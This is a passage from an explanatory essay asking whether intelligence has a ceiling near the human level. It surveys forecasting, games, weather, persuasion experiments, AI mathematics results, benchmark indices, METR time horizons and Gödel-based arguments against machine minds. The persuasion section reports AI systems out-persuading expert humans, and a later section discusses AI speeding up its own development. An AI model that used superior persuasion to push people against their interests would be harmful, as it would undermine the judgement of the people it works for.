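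If economies or ecosystems are irreducible, even a superintelligence would have to simulate them step by step to know exactly what they will do. It could still run the simulation faster than events unfold if it knew the starting conditions well enough. Many practical questions can also be answered without simulating the whole process. For example, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

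### Elections, persuasion and long-term plans

Elections and wars depend on large numbers of people reacting to one another, so it may be impossible to predict them much better than experts already do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in these tasks comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and that trained people are already close to the lowest error possible. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that evidence has refuted these predictions or soon will.

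Even if people are close to the limit, a small advantage may still be worth a lot. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, given everything anyone knows. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and nobody with the same information can expect to do better. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, which looks almost as good.

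But suppose the second forecaster sells 60-cent tickets that pay a dollar if the event happens. The first forecaster can buy them and make an average profit of 10 cents each, a return of 17%. After a hundred such bets on unrelated events, the buyer has about a 1% chance of having lost money. So a difference that is hard to see in the scores can decide a contest with many rounds.

The limit on accuracy also depends on what the forecaster knows. Somebody who had seen private polls might correctly put the chance at 95%. An AI that could read and remember far more than any team of people might have a lower minimum error, even if nobody could improve on the team's reasoning.

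Persuasion may have a limit because it depends on what the listener wants as well as on the speaker's skill. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, point out that being more intelligent than a dog doesn't help much in convincing it to give up a bone. That seems right, although a person who understands dogs will offer it something it likes better.

Barak and Edelman argue mainly that sophisticated methods predict the near future much better than simple ones, but that this advantage shrinks for more distant events until they do no better than a rule of thumb. Long-term plans for a company or a country depend on distant consequences, and nobody can judge such a strategy with confidence until someone has tried it, whereas engineers can assess a bridge design before anyone builds it. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer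 than as a chief executive. They add that an AI with long-term plans would have to compete against people who had AI engineers and advisers of their own.

Barak and Edelman support this with cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave recruits. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average. Doctors had scored 1.2 standard deviations above it, though they earned only a third as much. If the ability to process information were the key to leading companies, Barak and Edelman would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average.

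The army's test could not have shown that, because its scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. Even a group in which everyone got the top score would be only two standard deviations above the average. It is still surprising that the doctors scored higher than the executives. Perhaps companies choose their leaders for confidence or connections, but Barak and Edelman doubt that companies would pay executives so much if more intelligent ones would do a better job. The harder problem for their argument is that the scores cover only the range of human intelligence. Even if slightly more intelligent people make no better chief executives, we can't conclude much about a machine that is far more intelligent than any person.

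A commenter on the essay objected that Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every kind of elaborate plan, while an AI needs to find only one that works. That is a fair point, but the plan would still have to survive events nobody could foresee. An AI might do better with a series of short plans that it revised as events unfolded, and then its advantage in short-term tasks would also help it in the long term.

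### Waiting for data and experiments

Amodei suggests thinking about these limits in terms of the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning the benefit of adding a little more of it. Economists think about other resources this way. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what else these AIs would need that might be in short supply.

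A lack of data may limit what more intelligence can achieve. Particle physicists have many theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them, and Amodei is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better. If two theories predict the same results in every experiment so far, those results can't show which is true. A more intelligent physicist might find a flaw in one of the theories or design a cheaper experiment, but somebody would still have to run it.

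Time also limits what more intelligence can achieve. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for cells to grow. Researchers who think ten times as fast will finish in 1.9 years. Those who think a hundred times as fast will finish in 1.09 years, and no increase in speed can bring the total below one year. The first tenfold increase saves more than eight years, but the second saves less than ten months. If the project instead requires nine years of waiting and one of thinking, faster thinking can save at most one year.

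Experiments on people are slower still because mistakes can harm them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but their development has taken more than two decades because engineers can't let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem with drug trials and economic policy, where they think societies should not allow a rapid increase in experiments just to help AI learn. Like Thorstad, they argue that change will be slow, not that there is a ceiling, and they say they are not claiming that AI progress will stop.

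The calculation about the ten-year project assumes that everyone does the same experiments. Better researchers might need fewer experiments or run many at once. Sometimes reasoning can replace an experiment. AlphaFold, which was trained on laboratory results, can often predict in minutes a protein shape that would have taken biologists months or years to work out.

People can also make discoveries from results that are already published. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that papers on fish oil described changes in the blood that might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that restricts circulation in the fingers. Hardly anyone had read both the papers on fish oil and the papers on Raynaud's. He suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. Doctors still needed the trial, but Swanson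 had saved them from testing many other substances first.

Amodei thinks many more discoveries are waiting to be made. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He argues that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many of the discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

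Discoveries can easily seem more obvious in hindsight than they were. During those 25 years, biologists also had to find out what CRISPR did and how it worked, which took experiments as well as ingenuity. Amodei says a lack of support from other scientists has also delayed some discoveries, and gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. A more intelligent inventor might have had the same trouble getting support.

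He expects intelligence to get around many of these obstacles eventually. For example, an AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or help build a larger particle accelerator. The laws of physics would remain absolute limits. On this view, the returns to intelligence may be low at first and rise later, as better tools remove the bottlenecks.

Diminishing returns are also why Amodei expects AI's work on improving itself to matter less than many people think. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on LessWrong, a commenter objects that Amodei gives no reason why AI would stay close to the level of the best humans for five to ten years after reaching it. The objection is strong because the obstacles Amodei describes in biology do not all apply to AI research. AI researchers do most of their experiments on computers,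 so they do not have to wait for cells to grow, though they do have to wait for new models to train, which can take months. A machine could therefore become much more intelligent while its work on cancer still depended on how fast cells divide.

### Whether more thinkers would be enough

The researcher Ajeya Cotra has predicted that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably need no more than a year or two to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, divides this prediction into two claims. The first is that AIs will improve very quickly once they can do all of AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could then build almost anything within a few years. The second claim holds only if a shortage of extremely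 capable workers is the main obstacle to new technology, and Epoch AI says that hardly anyone has investigated whether it is.

Epoch AI proposes studying one technology at a time. Researchers would define the technology precisely and specify how many AI workers there are, how capable and fast they are, and what machinery they control. They would then estimate how long the AIs would take to build it. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build it in a few years, more intelligent ones presumably could too. If they could not, the researchers would at least know which obstacles greater intelligence would have to overcome.

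The only public example Epoch AI knows of is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build. He calculated that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks. At one doubling a month, it would grow a thousandfold in ten months. If his calculation is right, construction time would not limit the energy supply for long once the robots existed. We can't infer from it how long other technologies would take, particularly those that need long trials or depend on physics that nobody yet understands.

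People have sometimes worked out in advance what a future technology would need. In 1903, without a single test flight, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen could get a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not. It still took engineers another 41 years to get a rocket there. Epoch AI admits that it chose this example because the prediction was correct, and that a full list of such predictions might look much worse.

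## How far machines have passed humans where skill can be measured

If humans are close to the highest possible intelligence, machines that overtake the best humans should not get much further. Machines have overtaken us in several fields where we can measure how far ahead they are. In some games, we can also compare humans and machines with perfect play.

### Games

| Game | Best human result | Best machine result | Limit |
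|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in over 40 years | Chinook cannot lose | A draw, proved in 2007 |
| Heads-up limit hold'em (poker) | Professionals narrowly lost a match to a program in 2008 | Cepheus loses less than 0.001 big blinds a hand to any opponent | Zero loss, almost reached in 2015 |
| Chess | Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2,882 | Stockfish is at about 3,650 on a separate scale for computers | Probably a draw, but nobody has proved it |
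| Go | Lee Sedol won one game of five against AlphaGo in 2016 | AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0 | Unknown |

Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked out the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached those positions. The work took from 1989 to 2007. No future program can do better than theirs, Chinook, against a perfect opponent, but the best human, Marion Tinsley, was already close to the limit. In 1992, he played 39 games against an earlier version of Chinook, winning four, losing two and drawing 33.

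Poker involves luck and hidden cards, so even a perfect player loses many hands. In heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes, a perfect strategy is one that no opponent can beat on average when the players take turns as dealer. Michael Bowling and colleagues, also at Alberta, almost found such a strategy in 2015. Their program Cepheus played against itself for the equivalent of centuries of computer time and kept shifting towards the choices that would have earned it more. Someone who played it 12 hours a day for 70 years could not reliably tell that it was imperfect.

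Polaris, the program that beat the professionals in 2008, was much weaker. Researchers later calculated that a perfect opponent would have beaten it by a wide margin. The professionals were therefore probably further from perfect play than Tinsley was in checkers, though nobody has measured how far.

In chess, the gap between people and perfect play is large. Human and computer ratings come from separate pools of players, so they are only roughly comparable, but a player rated 770 points below an opponent would score about 1% of the points on average. Handicap games also suggest a large gap. In 2016, the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, giving him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won one and drew three.

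The best chess programs are probably close to perfect. When Google DeepMind's AlphaZero played against itself, it drew 88% of games with one second per move and 98% with one minute. If a perfect player beat such a program in 2% of games and drew the rest, its rating would be only 7 points higher. A perfect player might do better, since a program playing itself may not detect mistakes that both sides make. But the computer scientist Kenneth Regan found a similar limit using human games. He compared players' ratings with the average size of their mistakes, and the trend reaches zero mistakes at a rating of about 3,570. So chess has a ceiling, and it seems to be several hundred points above the best human's rating.

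Go has more room above human skill. Before AlphaGo, professionals often guessed that they would need a head start of about three stones to compete with a perfect player. In 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone head start and won. Yet even programs that easily beat every professional are far from perfect and can make terrible mistakes. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, using a strategy that made KataGo lose a large group of stones. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a similar program.

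### Weather

The best physics-based computer models give useful weather forecasts for about ten days. Machine-learned models, which find patterns in past weather records, have recently overtaken them on many measures. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 comparisons with a leading physics-based model. No human forecaster without a computer could compete with either kind of model.

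Lorenz's limit of two to three weeks is not far above this. The meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit in 2019 by running detailed simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Making the initial errors ten times smaller extended useful forecasts by at most about five days, and reducing them further added little.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenged this limit using GraphCast. The researchers ran forecasts for dates throughout 2020, compared each one with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have made it more accurate. With those changes, the average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

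Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing what the weather turned out to be. The researchers were testing whether better starting conditions could make long forecasts possible. But some of the adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's own errors rather than errors in the weather data. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting conditions to another machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked after only four days.

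A more basic problem with using such models to test the limit is that they may make the weather seem more predictable than it is. Lorenz's limit depends on the rapid growth of very small errors. In 2023, the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig found that such errors grow quickly in physics-based models but not in Pangu-Weather. The 2025 result is a reason to keep testing the two-week limit, but weak evidence against it. Weather forecasting probably has a ceiling not far above what machines can already do.

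### Forecasting events

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Each side gives probabilities for the same questions and scores more points for giving a higher probability to what actually happens. Results from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, show how the gap has changed:

| Season | Bots' average score per question, compared with the professionals |
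|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, a team 20 points behind the professionals gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than they did, and a team 0.26 points behind gave it about 0.3% less. The summer 2026 gap was far too small to be statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 93% of the time if the two teams were equally good. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

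Other comparisons are slightly more favourable to machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. It also cites a Forecasting Research Institute analysis that found AI had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that tournaments like the Cup are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

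A tie between humans and machines could mean that both are close to the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, or that improving machines are just overtaking humans. The bots closed nearly all of a 20-point gap in about a year and then barely moved for one season, which is too short a time to tell whether their progress has stopped or only paused.

A better test would be to average the two teams' forecasts. If the average reliably scored better than either team, each must have missed something the other knew, so neither was at the limit. The bots also have faults that their developers may be able to fix. Telling the Future reports that the bots cannot read some web pages, and that they sometimes misapply probability or are too confident. It concludes that they are not close to their ceiling.

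Profits on prediction markets are another sign that better forecasts are possible. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi. Luck may explain some of this, since people notice the most successful of many traders. Even so, the combined judgement of Kalshi's traders was probably less accurate than it could have been. For now, event forecasting is the best candidate for a skill in which humans are already near the ceiling, but the evidence is also consistent with machines moving well ahead.

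### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human persuaders, who included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. This was true even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also almost three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for charity.

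The researchers then gave the experts a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past conversations and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The AI still won, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, the coached experts tied with it. The AI seems to have won mainly because it could provide a lot of information very quickly.

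This partly supports the view that humans are near a ceiling. The best human persuaders may choose their words about as well as a machine can, at least when both can say the same amount. But real conversations don't hold both sides to the same typing speed, and an advantage in speed was enough to beat the world's best debaters, as Deutsch's critics might expect.

Nobody knows the limit of persuasion. It must depend partly on the listener, since some people will not change their minds whatever they hear. The experiments tested only text conversations, so they don't show whether an AI could outdo a skilled person who meets someone face to face or builds trust over years.

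### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level math problems with definite answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI released the set in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later corrected the set, leaving 43. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Different experts wrote the problems, and probably no single mathematician could solve them all in a reasonable time.

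A correct final answer does not prove that the reasoning was sound, so the First Proof project asks AI systems for complete proofs. Mathematicians submit problems they have solved without publishing the solutions, and expert referees grade the AI systems' proofs without knowing who wrote them (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). In June 2026, the best system solved six or seven of ten problems (Howlett, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, 2026).

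In the October 2026 round, each system had 24 hours and no human help. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, a system that combines several AI models, solved nine for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system. However, the referees judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative scores for exposition.

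Human mathematicians had already solved all ten of those problems. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten others that were still open, including the construction of a "non-sofic" group, whose existence had been a central question in group theory. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the model also wrote the arguments in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People still have to check that the statement proved is the one mathematicians care about. OpenAI said it had also tried other major problems without success.

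The most famous result came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely connected with prime numbers. He had worked on it with Anthropic's AI system, Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

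The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later, after running it through several independent checking programs. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the groups also confirmed that Alpöge's statement was identical to Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The logical checks are strong evidence that the proof is correct, though mathematicians have yet to absorb its ideas.

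Other results have been checked less. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Genewein and colleagues note that many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI has acknowledged that the rest could contain errors.

Mathematics is the strongest evidence here against a ceiling near the human level. Many of the world's best mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years to prove the Riemann Hypothesis before a human working with Claude produced a proof. Because a human was involved, we can't credit the proof to a machine alone. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also says that a separate, human-only proof of a more general version was announced on the same day. If that proof is also correct, humans could solve the problem without Claude, and Claude may mostly have sped up the work.

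The proof may also become easier for people to follow. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This supports Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever a machine discovers, given a good enough explanation. It doesn't suggest that people would have found the explanation as quickly without the machine.

In checkers, weather forecasting and probably the forecasting of world events, the task itself limits how much better even a perfect player or forecaster could do. Perfect play in checkers ends in a draw, and nobody can measure the atmosphere precisely enough to forecast the weather months ahead. These limits would apply to any mind, but they don't show that intelligence itself has a ceiling. Chess has a limit too, but humans are far below it, and nobody has found a limit close to the human level in Go or mathematics.

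### What a perfect score shows

AI systems now get almost every question right on some tests, so their scores can level off even if the systems keep improving. A bright ten-year-old and a professor of mathematics may both score 100% on a test of ten easy sums, because none of the questions is hard enough to separate them. If the professor learns more mathematics, the professor's score will stay the same.

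Even on questions like those in the test, a perfect score does not prove that a system never fails. A system that fails 5% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting all 43 questions right. A far more reliable system, which fails once in a million questions, would almost certainly get the same score.

The scale can also stop at the human level by design. In ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests, an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. A score of 100% means it finishes every game as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, which GPT-6 Astra scored with the standard software. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. A machine that needed half as many moves as people could hardly score higher, so the test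 can't show whether people are close to Chollet's optimality bound.

A high score may also be weak evidence of ability outside the test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models had beaten people on a test of reading comprehension by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. When a test becomes too easy, researchers write a harder one, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. So a series of tests, each levelling off near 100%, can't show whether AI progress as a whole is slowing down.

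### Measuring progress across many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single scale. It assumes that the chance of a model getting a question right depends on the difference between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s is how sharply the chance of success changes with ability. If C equals D, the model gets half the questions right. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together by choosing the values that best fit the results. It can add harder tests to the index as old ones become too easy, because some models will have taken both the old and the new.

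According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The pace rose from about 9 points a year between the first two models to almost 16 between the last two, so these figures show no sign that progress is flattening.

These scores don't rule out a distant ceiling, though. The formula's predictions depend on C and D only through their difference, so adding 1,000 to every ability and difficulty would change no prediction, and neither would doubling them all and halving s. Epoch AI fixed the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A model with 167 points is therefore not 11% more intelligent than one with 150, and no number on the scale marks the best possible performance.

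The technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a gain of five points corresponds to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability. At 15 points a year, that length doubles three times a year, an eightfold increase.

Under Ord's logistic equation, a distant ceiling barely slows growth at first. If the ceiling on task length were a thousand times today's level, task length would grow a hundredfold in a little over two years, and the index would still be rising by 13.5 points a year. Epoch AI's estimates of the recent rate range from 14 to 15 points a year, so a slowdown of that size would be hard to notice. A steady rise in the index is evidence against a ceiling just above today's models, but it is almost no evidence for or against a much higher one.

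### Whether AI progress is flattening

METR's time horizon has more meaningful units, because it is a length of time. It is usually given for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. It considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test is almost at its limit, but AI systems may still be able to improve.

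Critics doubt that we can infer much about ordinary work from these horizons. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a system that fails half the time is not reliable. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR's tasks are unlike most real ones because a computer can grade them and they don't involve working with anyone else. These are good reasons not to treat a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of a person's job. But they don't show that progress has slowed, since the tasks were equally artificial when the horizon was four minutes.

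In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal models, including some the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

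METR also described weaknesses in its estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress.

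Evidence from real research is less impressive. Using figures from Google and OpenAI on how their staff use AI, Naam finds that the systems are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview was 80% reliable on METR tasks of about 4 hours. One reason may be that an expert who knows a project can do a task much faster than the programmers METR timed. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict.

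That is the best evidence that progress may be slowing where it matters most. But it covers only a few months, and researchers choose which tasks to give AI. If they attempt harder tasks as the systems improve, the success rate at each task length could stay flat.

AI models also made only small gains in METR's own experiment with a real research task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two between May 2024 and March 2026. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work. It gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. At the estimated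 cost, people would have gained about 4% with $10,000.

These AI systems were clearly worse than the best humans at finding improvements, although newer models did better than older ones. If the results are typical, machines could surpass humans on problems whose answers are easy to check but stay behind on messier research for some time. Ord expected this kind of unevenness because of how developers train current systems.

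## The case that machines stop short because minds are not machines

Better training might remove a machine's weakness at messy research, but some philosophers and mathematicians argue that human minds can do things no computer will ever do, however engineers build or train it. Their reasons range from a theorem of logic to a non-physical soul, and some of these thinkers are materialists. To support a ceiling, they must name something that machines will fail to do, because machines that don't understand what they are doing could still outperform people at every task.

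### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, exact enough for a computer to check every step. The standard one for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about whole numbers.

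Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also describe what a system proves. For any such system S, he could construct a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G". Suppose S did prove G. Checking a proof is simple arithmetic, so S would also prove that G has a proof. That is the negation of G, so S would be inconsistent. If S is consistent, then it does not prove G, so G is true.

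Gödel's second theorem follows from the first. If S is consistent, it cannot prove the arithmetical statement that S is consistent.

### Lucas against the machine

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used the first theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows fixed rules from a fixed starting point, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system.
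2. If that system is consistent, the machine will never produce the system's Gödel sentence.
3. A human can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Giving the machine the missing sentence as an extra axiom creates a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence that it can't prove. Even a machine that automatically adds an infinite list of Gödel sentences has another one that isn't on the list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas thought of his argument as a method for refuting each proposed machine model of the mind in turn.

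The problem lies in the third premise. A human can prove only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, points out that PA can prove this too, so a machine can get just as far. To go further, the human has to know that S is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, but the relevant system would have to capture everything a human mathematician could ever prove. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that such a system might be so complicated that nobody could understand it well enough to write down its Gödel sentence.

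The Harvard philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard it can be to recognise consistency. Suppose somebody adds the Riemann Hypothesis to Peano arithmetic (PA) as an axiom. If the hypothesis is true, the new system is consistent. If it is false, a finite calculation can expose it, so PA can refute it and the new system is inconsistent. Knowing whether the system is consistent therefore means knowing whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody did. If the proof that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 is correct, people now know, but they found out with a computer's help and not by seeing directly that the system was consistent.

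Human mathematicians may not be consistent. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas's argument does not apply to it. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Lucas replied that such errors are lapses rather than policies, because people abandon a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert both halves. But a machine can also correct itself. AI systems that write proofs often make mistakes and try again when a checking program rejects the result.

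C. H. Whiteley parodied the argument in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." The sentence is true, because Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted it. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but that does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

### Gödel's either-or

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorem. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that the human mind can never solve, or both.

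His reasoning concerned an idealised mathematician with unlimited time who never makes a mistake. Suppose some formal system proves exactly what this mathematician can prove. Everything it proves is true, so the system is consistent and there must be some truth about numbers that it cannot prove. The mathematician then cannot prove that truth either. To avoid this conclusion, one has to deny that a formal system could match the mathematician.

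Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he could prove it. Koellner supports his caution with two results. William Reinhardt showed that the principles Lucas relies on are consistent with the idealised mind being a machine. Timothy Carlson showed that they are even consistent with the mind *knowing* that it is a machine, though not with it knowing which machine it is. Similarly, someone can know that a lottery has a winning ticket without knowing which ticket will win. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, also concludes that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that the mind is not mechanical.

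*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges the idea that machines have a blind spot. It argues that what matters is whether any actual derivation ends in a contradiction, and that Peano arithmetic (PA) can verify this for its own derivations even though it can't prove the sentence Gödel used to express consistency. Lucas could reply that humans can assert that sentence and PA can't. But it is hard to see what a machine would lose in practice if it can check every derivation it makes.

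### Penrose's uncomputable physics

Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in 1989 and a new one in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. The new one goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning, and that she accepts this about herself.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So she knows that F is sound, and that it remains sound when she adds the assumption that she is F.
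3. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true.
4. But the enlarged system now captures all her reasoning, and it can't prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

Chalmers thinks the second step is the most vulnerable, and argues that knowing one's own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, the contradiction would arise whether or not the reasoner was a machine. Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes but says they can tell these apart from "unassailable" truths. McDermott complained that Penrose never made clear what "unassailable" means. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory of truth and proof can express the argument in a straightforward way. It describes a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because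 of a feature the paper calls pathological.

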